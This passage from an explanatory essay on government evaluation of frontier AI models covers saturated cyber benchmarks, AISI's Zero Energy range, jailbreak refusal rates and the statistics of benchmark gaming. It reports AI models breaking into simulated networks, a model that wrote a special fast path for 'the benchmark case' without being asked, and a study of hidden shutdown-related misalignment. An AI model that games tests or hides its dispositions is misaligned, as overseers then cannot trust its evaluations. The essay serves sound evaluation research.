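Slater is right if the purpose is to rank models. Suppose a new model halves its predecessor's failure rate, from 40% to 20%. On 200 items the expected gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the ministry will almost certainly notice it. If a later model halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the expected gap is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The ministry would need about 2,300 items to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, if the chance errors in the two scores are unrelated.

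A fitness test, by contrast, remains useful when almost every candidate passes. Most people who drive regularly could pass a driving test, but its purpose is to keep out the few who can't drive safely. If the ministry needs a tool that finds 90% of flaws, it should be pleased when every model on offer finds 98%.

Saturation even makes the decision easier. The stricter pass mark of 188 guards against lucky passes but rejects most models with a true rate of 92%. A model with a true rate of 98% fails at that mark only about 0.02% of the time, so when good models are this far above the requirement, the ministry can use the stricter mark and reject almost none of them.

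Some tests are supposed to be saturated from the start. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that it had found in earlier rounds of testing. A regression test like this checks whether old weaknesses have come back, so the only satisfactory score is close to 100%.

This defence of saturated tests works only if the pass mark is based on what the job requires. If the ministry chose 180 because it was the best score any model had achieved in 2025, then every model passing now doesn't show that any of them is good enough. The job can also become harder. Once attackers have models that find subtle flaws, a defender's tool that finds 90% of the obvious ones may no longer be adequate.

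### Hazard tests and "cannot rule out"

Many hazard tests use tasks that are easier than causing the harm they test for. In its original hazard test, the ministry clears a model that scores below 70, on the reasoning that a model that can't find flaws in small programs can't break into a hospital. This reasoning holds if the elicitation was good. A high score means only that the ministry can't rule out the danger, because breaking into a hospital also takes other skills.

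The test is useful as long as most harmless models score low. Suppose one model in five could attack a hospital, 99% of those score at least 70, and the ministry stops every model that reaches that score. When the ministry writes the test, only 10% of the harmless models reach 70. It clears about 72% of all models, and 71% of the models it stops are dangerous. Two years later, 95% of the harmless models reach 70. The ministry now clears about 4% of all models, and only 21% of those it stops are dangerous, hardly more than the 20% expected if it stopped models at random.

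When evaluators say they "cannot rule out" a capability, this can reflect the limits of their tests as much as the ability of the model. Evaluators who never write a harder test will eventually have to say this about every new model.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the level above "High" in its safety framework. In September it released Astra as its first model at that level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, and that it found exploitable zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in browsers and operating systems without human help. The perfect score alone would have supported only "cannot rule out", because it doesn't show how much harder the items could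 have been before Astra failed. The zero-days are much better evidence, since finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software is close to the harm itself.

A developer that restricts a model because of a "cannot rule out" finding accepts the risk of a false fail. The caution seems justified in Astra's case, given what the UK government found later that year.

### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. AISI says that experts built its ranges as chains of attack steps, and that the ranges have lacked features of well-defended real networks, such as people who respond to an attack.

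One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. Security professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

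AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. A model starts on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems, and has to recover the stored hash of an administrator's password in the research part.

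In The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find one that the designers didn't know about.

The results, published on December 1, were:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
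| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was the fastest of the 12 runs, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

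Contamination is an unlikely explanation. The range was new, nobody had written down a solution, and AISI ran the tests with the internet off.

A mistake in the set-up made the task easier. The range's router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. The models have therefore saturated Zero Energy as AISI ran it, but the intended version may be harder for them.

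The test had other limits, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections didn't work in the simulation, and no defenders were watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

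Statistically, Zero Energy is a single item that each Astra model attempted about a dozen times. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and they give no error margin for other networks. A one-item test can also go from unsolvable to saturated with a single new model. The Last Ones gave earlier warning, because evaluators could see models completing more of its 32 steps before any model finished.

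### How long a hard test lasts

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The Zero Energy range is an extreme case, since models solved it as soon as it was ready. It still separated GPT-5.6 Sol from both Astra models, but there was never a period when every model failed it, so AISI could never use it to rule out this level of ability.

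The ministry can estimate how hard a new test must be to last. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If a test takes b months to build, should last another u months, and the doubling time is d months, its tasks must be longer than today's models can manage by a factor of

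2^((b + u) ÷ d)

Suppose a benchmark takes five months to build and is used for a year. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every five months, it will grow by a factor of 2^3.4, or about 11, over that time. At the older pace of one doubling every eight months, the factor would have been about 4. If today's models can do tasks that take an expert 10 hours, the new tasks should take an expert more than 100. Having one expert try each of 200 such tasks, to check that they can be solved, would take about 12 person-years.

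This is a rough guide, because AISI calls the set of tasks behind the trend "narrow" and says recent models have exceeded its earlier trends. The trend also gave AISI no warning of Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards.

A classified test probably takes longer to build than an unclassified one, because its writers need security clearances. A ministry that took a year to build one would need a factor of about 28 to get the same year of use.

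### Time, cost and open-ended tasks

A saturated test can still distinguish between models if it measures the time and money each success takes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical success rates on Zero Energy, but the newer model's median run took roughly a third of the time and 40% of the money. Slater also wants benchmarks to measure the effort or cost of an attack. The ministry could set its threshold at, say, $1,000 per successful break-in, on the grounds that many criminals could afford that.

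The average cost of a success has to include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $100 and three in ten succeed, each success costs $333 on average. A developer that halves its prices halves the measured cost of an attack, even though the model hasn't changed. Running time similarly depends on the speed of the chips. Counting tokens avoids both problems, though a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens.

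Evaluators can also use tasks without a fixed maximum. Irregular, a testing company that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, asks models to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on its test, FrontierCyber:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

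Both models are still far from the test's maximum score. At the Elite level both score zero, so the ministry can't tell them apart there, just as it couldn't if both had perfect scores. The difficulty labels also seem to be a poor guide to what models find difficult, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. If Elite challenges aren't much harder for models than Hard ones, models may start to solve some of them.

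Open-ended tasks don't give the ministry a clear pass mark. A model that finds no flaws in a real browser may lack the skill, or there may be none left to find. Once a company repairs a flaw, the next model can't take quite the same test. But finding a flaw is convincing evidence of skill, as with Astra's zero-days.

### Harder tests in reserve

The ministry could build its next test while models are still failing the current one, and keep it locked away until it is needed. But a reserve test goes out of date even if nobody opens it, and its pass mark has to represent the same level of danger as the old test's pass mark.

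A test that no model can solve is also hard to check. If AISI had tried only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the failures might have meant either that the model was too weak or that the network had no way in. AISI could have ruled out the second explanation by planting a route, but that would have made the test less realistic. The ministry might compromise by using several ranges, some with planted routes and some without. It would then know that at least the planted ones were solvable, and it could see progress before a model solved them all.

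### Relying on safeguards instead of ability

When evaluators can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they can check whether the deployed system prevents people from using that ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

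If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI may notice and block the account, or higher, because an attacker learns from each refusal. The 8.5% is OpenAI's own figure, and the GAO's covert tests showed that patient investigators could get past the safeguards of four earlier products. Successful jailbreaks may also differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. According to Axios, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners on a benchmark that measures the outcome and impact of a jailbreak rather than just whether one is possible.

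Safeguards also don't protect against somebody who has the weights. AISI's work suggests that open models are four to six months behind the leading closed ones, and the NCSC's Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to arrive during 2027. A government that allows the release of a closed model because of its safeguards may therefore gain only some months for defenders to use the model to repair their systems. That time could help a lot, but only if defenders make the repairs.

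### Thresholds relative to the leading model

A government can avoid building ever harder tests by setting its threshold relative to the best model. The unpublished US framework of August 2026 reportedly covers models with "state of the art" capabilities. Such a threshold rises as the best model improves, so a few models will always be above it, and those are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

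A relative threshold can exempt a dangerous model just because other models score higher. Suppose the ministry reviews any model within 5 points of the best score on its 100 programs. Model A leads with 74 and gets a review. Six months later a competitor scores 90, so a new model that scores 74 doesn't need a review, although a criminal could do as much damage with it as with model A. In June, the US government was worried enough about GPT-5.6 Sol to ask OpenAI to restrict its release. By December, Sol was far behind the Astra models on Zero Energy, so an equivalent model from another company might escape review.

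A relative threshold also requires a ranking, which a saturated test can't provide. If the best model scores 99%, the 5-point rule covers one that scores 95%, even though that model misses five times as many flaws. The ministry also has to decide which models to include in the comparison. A developer might have a stronger model that it uses only internally, and if the ministry includes it, the developer's public release may no longer be state of the art.

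A fixed threshold has the opposite disadvantage, since every serious new model may exceed it within a year or two. The ministry could use a relative rule to decide which models to test first, and a fixed one to decide what precautions they need. It might raise the fixed threshold if the ability became less harmful, for example because hospitals had repaired the flaws such models can find, or if attackers already had the same ability from open models, because stopping one more release would then achieve little.

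## How repeated testing weakens a pass

A model with a true rate of 88% has a 23% chance of reaching 180 out of 200 by luck in a single attempt at the ministry's fitness test. If the model scores 176, its developer can change something, call the result a new version and ask for another test, perhaps every month until a version passes.

Each additional attempt gives a model another chance to pass by luck. The results can also guide the developer's later versions and so gradually fit them to the particular test items, even though nobody at the company has seen those items, an effect researchers call adaptive reuse.

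### Luck over several attempts

Suppose the developer submits five versions, all with a true rate of 88%, and the ministry writes 200 fresh items for each. Each version fails with probability 0.773, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.773⁵ ≈ 0.72

The developer needs only one pass. On a hazard test with the same mark, a model with a true rate of 92% passes by scoring below 180 about 12% of the time. If the developer tests five such versions, at least one passes 47% of the time.

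A ministry would probably use the same 200 items each time, because items are expensive. Much of the luck in a score comes from which items happen to be on the test, so the five versions would share that luck. If they answer every item identically, they all get the same score, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 23%. Real versions fall somewhere between identical and independent. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one passes is about 53%.

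That doesn't make a fixed set safer overall. If a model passes by luck, the ministry will probably catch it by retesting with fresh items. If a fixed set of 200 items happens to be easy for the model, it will be just as easy the second time.

### Stricter marks

The ministry can allow for several attempts by raising the pass mark. A mark of 188 keeps the chance of a false pass below 5% for any model with a true rate under 90%, but only for one attempt. For five attempts, the ministry divides the 5% by five and sets a mark that such a model reaches no more than 1% of the time. That mark is 190, which a model with a true rate of 90% reaches 0.8% of the time. The chance of a false pass in any of the five attempts is then at most 4%, however similar the versions are, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union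 bound). However, the higher mark also reduces the chance that a model with a true rate of 92% passes a given attempt, from 18% to 7%.

If the ministry doesn't know how many attempts to expect, it can use a sequential rule that allows a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous chance on each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The pass marks for the first five attempts would be 189, 190, 191, 192 and 192. This rule also gives the developer a reason to send its best version first.

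Regulators of medical software have the same problem, because developers update their products often and labelled patient data is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops sequential rules for reusing one test set, and notes that successive versions are usually highly correlated. Because such versions tend to pass or fail together, adding up their separate chances of error is overcautious. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a regulator that approves a series of updates. Policies that did not control the error rate regularly led to "bio-creep", a gradual decline in quality from one approval to the next. Two policies that controlled it limited the decline without blocking many useful updates.

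### Learning from the results

Adaptive reuse of held-out data can make a worthless model look good. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled each record by the equivalent of a coin toss. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. They simulated an analyst who looks for attributes that appear to correlate with the label in 10,000 training records, checks each one on 10,000 held-out records, and combines the 500 best. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records because the analyst had already used them to choose the attributes.

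A developer that gets only pass/fail results can do something similar. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions. On a test of 2,000 yes/no questions with a pass mark of 50%, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits 500 versions that answer at random.
2. It keeps the versions that passed, about 250 of them.
3. Its final version gives whichever answer most of the kept versions gave.

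Each kept version beat a coin toss on these questions by about 0.9 points on average. Those small advantages add up in the vote, so the final version scores about 61% on these questions, though it would score 50% on new ones.

Blum and Hardt assumed that contestants could see the questions but not the answers. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, used a form of the attack that doesn't require seeing the questions either. Each of their submissions was a random rule that sent each prompt to one of two language models. They then kept the rules that did well and used a vote among them to choose which model should answer each prompt. A developer could submit such rules to a classified test without knowing any of its items.

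### A limit on the inflation

Pass/fail results can raise a score only so far above the true rate. If the first version passes, the developer will build one particular second version, and if it fails, a different one. Each further result doubles the number of possibilities, so after k results the final model is one of at most 2^k. The developer could have planned all of these models before the ministry chose its items, so none of them was fitted to the items in advance. The score can still be inflated because the results may steer the developer to a model that happens to suit those items.

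The limit then follows in three steps:

1. For one model chosen before the n items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a chance of at most e^(−2nε²) that the score exceeds the true rate by more than ε.
2. By the union bound, the chance that this happens to any of the 2^k models is at most 2^k × e^(−2nε²).
3. Setting that equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) ÷ 2n)

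With probability at least 1 − d, the final model's score exceeds its true rate by no more than ε. For d = 0.05, the limits in percentage points are:

| Earlier pass/fail results (k) | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 30.7 | 9.7 |

The same limits apply to how far a score can fall below the true rate, which is the worry on a hazard test.

These figures are worst cases. Even with no earlier results, the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points on 2,000 items, while the ordinary 95% margin for a model that scores about 90% is 1.1 points. But repeated testing can still inflate a score. The attack with 500 random versions gains 11 points, compared with the formula's limit of 30.

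The limit depends on several assumptions. The items must be independent random draws from the kind of task the ministry cares about. If they are related, n must be the effective number of items, which is smaller. The k results must be everything the developer learns about the items, so a leaked question would break this assumption, as would an official's remark that the model had struggled with web servers. The count k must also include results that the developer hears about from another company. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument in a tool for testing new versions of machine learning software, and assumes that the developer follows a fixed plan. That assumption matters less, because Dwork and colleagues show that the same argument works for a developer that makes random choices.

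The ministry can improve greatly on the table's figures if it stops using the items after the first pass. The developer will then have heard only "fail" before each attempt, so the tree has a single branch. Fifty attempts produce only 50 possible models instead of 2^50, and the limit on 2,000 items falls from 9.7 points to 4.2. The sequential marks of 189, 190 and so on also remain valid, even if the developer learns what it can from every failure. Renggli and colleagues' tool offers this as an option, and the user has to supply a new test set after the first pass.

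A less drastic version, which Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate, caps how many times one of the two answers can be given. If the ministry allows up to 50 attempts but stops after the second pass, only 1,276 sequences of results are possible, and the limit is 5.0 points.

### What full scores give away

If the ministry reports the number of correct answers out of 2,000, each result has 2,001 possible values instead of two. The tree then has 2,001^k branches, and k ln 2,001 replaces k ln 2 in the formula. One exact score adds as much to this term as 11 pass/fail results. After ten exact scores the limit is 14.1 points, compared with 5.0 after ten pass/fail results. Rounding the scores to the nearest five points would lower the limit to 9.1.

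Separate scores for each topic can do even more harm. Allouah and Duchi ran experiments on four language-model benchmarks with two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a profile of scores by task only when no earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The final submission ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average with the overall score and 95.2% with the profiles. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%.

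A government tester would not accept the 32,768 submissions that Allouah and Duchi allowed on three of the benchmarks, or even the 2,048 on the fourth. Allouah and Duchi also leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a ministry trying to help might well tell a developer how its model did on each type of flaw, and that feedback can make a later pass weaker evidence.

The ministry could instead tell the developer nothing. Renggli and colleagues calculate that measuring 32 versions of a model to within one percentage point, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, takes about 157,000 test items if the developer hears each pass/fail result, and about 63,000 if the results go only to somebody else. They regard 30,000 to 60,000 labelled examples a month as reasonable for many users, since an engineer can label one every two seconds. Writing a program with a hidden security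 flaw takes much longer, so the ministry will have to limit what it reveals rather than rely on a bigger test.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main proposal, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets a developer ask many more questions of a secret test set. It requires a second set of similar items that the developer can use freely. Adapted to the ministry's test, it works roughly as follows:

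1. The developer submits a new version, and the ministry looks up its score on the practice items.
2. The ministry runs the version on the secret items and compares the two scores. It allows a gap of, say, 4 points, with a little random noise added to this tolerance.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, the ministry reports the practice score. The developer already knew that number, so it learns only that the secret score is close to it.
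4. If the gap is larger, the ministry reports the secret score with some noise added. It then takes one unit from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the tolerance.
5. When the budget runs out, the ministry stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one secret item would barely change the probability of any answer. The developer therefore can't learn much about particular items, and a version can't easily overfit to them. Only the answers in step 4 use up the budget, so an honest developer whose practice scores are accurate can ask very many questions. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-toss experiment with this algorithm, its answers were within about 4 points of the truth.

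The method is poorly suited to a government pass mark. An answer that may be 4 points out can't separate an 88% model from a 92% one, and a company that failed because of a random number could reasonably complain. If the practice items resemble the secret ones closely enough to be useful, they also reveal the topics and format. The proof's formula also requires a huge test, about a million items for ten questions with a budget of one, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with looser settings than the proof requires, but a government that adopted them would be relying on experience instead of the guarantee.

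### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, needs no practice set and, in its basic form, no noise. They designed it for competitions, where the organizer only has to know the best score so far. The organizer picks a step size, such as 2 points, and then:

1. tests each new version on the secret items;
2. if the score beats the published best by more than the step, publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step;
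3. otherwise, publishes the old best again.

If four versions score 84, 85, 86.5 and 85.5, the developer sees 84, 84, 86 and 86. It can't tell that the second version scored slightly higher than the first, or that the fourth scored slightly lower than the third. The attack with random versions exploits those small differences.

The Ladder works because the published score can rise only a limited number of times, at most 50 with steps of 2 points. Most results are "no change", so the tree has far fewer branches than with full scores. The error grows in proportion to the cube root of (log(k) ÷ n), whereas with full scores an attacker can make it grow in proportion to the square root of (k ÷ n). Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step, which publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds its standard error.

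For a government test with few attempts, though, the Ladder's guarantee is weaker than the one for plain pass/fail results. With 2,000 items and 50 attempts, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a limit of about 25 points with the best choice of step, compared with 9.7 for pass/fail. After 1,000 attempts, the Ladder has the lower limit, at about 28 points compared with 42 for pass/fail.

The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A government tester would have to treat a developer and its subsidiaries as one participant, and perhaps do the same for companies that share their results with each other.

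### Whether reuse does harm in practice

Researchers reused some image benchmarks for almost a decade, so those benchmarks should show harm from adaptive reuse if it is usually serious. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models did worse on the new images, but each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new set. Later models, whose developers had had more time to adapt to the old images, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse.

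Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants see a public ranking while they work and a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in one Kaggle competition with about 1,800 submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers the further explanation that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a version almost the same as the last one reveals little new about the items.

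*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), often set against these findings, mostly concerns luck and selection. It examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. A few preferred companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they liked best. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Some of that gain could be genuine, because a company that tries ten different models may find a better one. But in an experiment on the real Arena, submitting several copies of the same model could also help, and that advantage can only come from luck.

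The ARC-AGI puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, are a closer match for a secret government test. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organizers used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores on them. They called this a significant risk of overfitting. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that participants could infer features of the hidden tasks from how scores changed each time they modified their entries. With so few tasks and so many scores, the formula above gives no protection. But the organizers didn't measure how much overfitting raised scores, and no single team saw all 10,000 results in detail.

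The similarity explanation also seems weaker for these puzzles. In 2020 the best submission solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the submissions together solved 49%, so different submissions evidently solved different tasks. The organizers have since changed the design, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks for the ranking during a competition and another 120 for the final scores.

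Most of the reassuring evidence comes from people who made changes by hand. Developers now also let a language model propose changes, test them and keep whatever scores best. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading models speed up programs for graphics chips this way. Of 53 programs that became faster on the tested settings, 16 (30%) showed no such gain, or gave wrong results, on settings not used in the search. One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested settings but slightly slower on the new one. The model had written a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case", although nobody had asked it to game the test.

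This is weaker evidence about reuse than the 30% figure makes it seem. The held-out settings often differed in kind from the tested ones, so some programs might have failed on them after a single round of testing. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, because the hardware left no room for a gain. The search also got detailed feedback that a classified test wouldn't provide, including the speed on each setting. The result still shows that a developer can unintentionally fit a model to a test.

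### How a government test compares

A government test has some advantages over a competition. A developer will probably make a handful of attempts, not thousands, and officials can limit the feedback to a single word. Under Executive Order 14409, some developers may never learn how their models did. A developer that hears nothing can't adapt its models to the test, so repeated attempts can help it only by chance. But it may still be able to infer the results. If the government asks for early access to one version and not to another, the developer has effectively learned how both did.

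The government also knows about every version it tests, whereas readers of Chatbot Arena saw only the published ones, so the government can count the attempts and adjust the mark. This could matter soon, because a developer can ask under the order whether its unfinished model is covered, and could in principle ask again after each change unless the unpublished framework limits this.

Other conditions are less favourable to classified tests. A classified test may have a few hundred items, whereas the public ranking in Blum and Hardt's Kaggle example used 3,600. Recht et al. and Roelofs et al. also mainly examined whether progress and rankings carried over to new items, which offers little reassurance to a government that compares one model with a fixed pass mark.

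Developers also have less reason than Kaggle contestants to avoid overfitting. A contestant who overfits to the public ranking will probably lose when the final test set decides the winner, but a developer that tunes its model to the government's only test faces no such penalty.

The ministry can keep 200 items for a final check. A version that passes the first test must also answer at least 188 of them correctly, and none of these items can have influenced its development. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a model with a true rate below 90% has at most a 3% chance of passing this check. Each set of items gives this full protection only once, because the developer also learns the result of the final check.

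## What a pass means after the model or the test has changed

Suppose the ministry buys a model that passed its fitness test and the final check. Three weeks later the developer retrains the model slightly to make its answers shorter and keeps the same name, but nobody has tested the new version. The ministry also has to replace test items that leak or that every model now solves, and 180 correct answers may be easier to get on the new set.

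In the US process, both the test and the model will probably change. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's summary of Executive Order 14409, notes that agencies must maintain the classified benchmarking process as well as develop it. The Next Web describes the August framework as a structure for deciding whether models still under development are covered, so the version the NSA assesses may differ from the one people eventually use.

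### The weights or the deployed system

Model A, which scored 74 on the ministry's original hazard test, might score only 10 behind a filter. If the ministry clears the deployed system based on the lower score, the developer can void the clearance by loosening one rule in the filter. If the ministry instead tests the weights with the filter off and good tools attached, later changes to the filter don't affect the clearance, but a better tool built next year might take a cleared model over the threshold.

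The choice is easier for a fitness test. The analysts will use the whole system, so the ministry should certify the whole system. Any of these changes can then void the pass:

- further training, including fine-tuning by a customer;
- storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, which engineers call quantization;
- new standing instructions, filters or tools;
- a different limit on how long the model reasons before it answers;
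- new chips or server software, or a fault that sends requests to the wrong machine.

A developer may not announce such changes, or even know about some of them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. Three times, rogue employees or a bad update altered the instructions given to the chatbot Grok on X. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

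Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the reasoning limit can hide a serious change in a model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about other matters, such as whether it would accept being shut down. With reasoning on, the model answered about as well as one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An office that tested such a model with reasoning on, and then switched it off to save money, would be using a system that behaved very differently from the one it tested. This is a preprint about small models that Kaplan damaged on purpose, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in commercial ones.

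### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that updates change a model's behaviour is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

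Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. Its own test of 500 composite numbers showed that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was good at telling primes from composites. The article also objected that the paper had counted programs as failures because of extra text around the code, without checking whether the code was correct.

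When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, GPT-4's drop on prime numbers remained. This may be because they drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which have an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, whereas the commentators had excluded numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues also added a check of the code, and that result reversed. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's programs passed their tests 52% of the time in March and 70% in June.

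The commentators argued more broadly that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its abilities stay the same. How much this should reassure the ministry depends on the test. A tool whose programs stop running is no longer fit for use, even if a better instruction would fix the problem. On a hazard test, the underlying ability matters more, because an attacker will look for the better instruction.

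The study is weak evidence about *silent* changes because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, it compared versions that were openly different. OpenAI had also acknowledged that an update might make GPT-4 worse at some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaplan, provide a closer example. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

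### Checking a served model from outside

A customer can look for silent changes without access to the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose a method that the ministry could use as follows:

1. On the day of the test, it sends the model 25 ordinary prompts, ten times each, and keeps the answers.
2. Some weeks later, it sends the same prompts again.
3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often they have the same character in the same place.
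4. If answers from the same day match clearly more often than answers from different days, the model has probably changed. To see how large a difference chance alone can produce, the ministry shuffles the two batches together many times and repeats the count.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, their method typically detected an alteration such as quantization 77% of the time.

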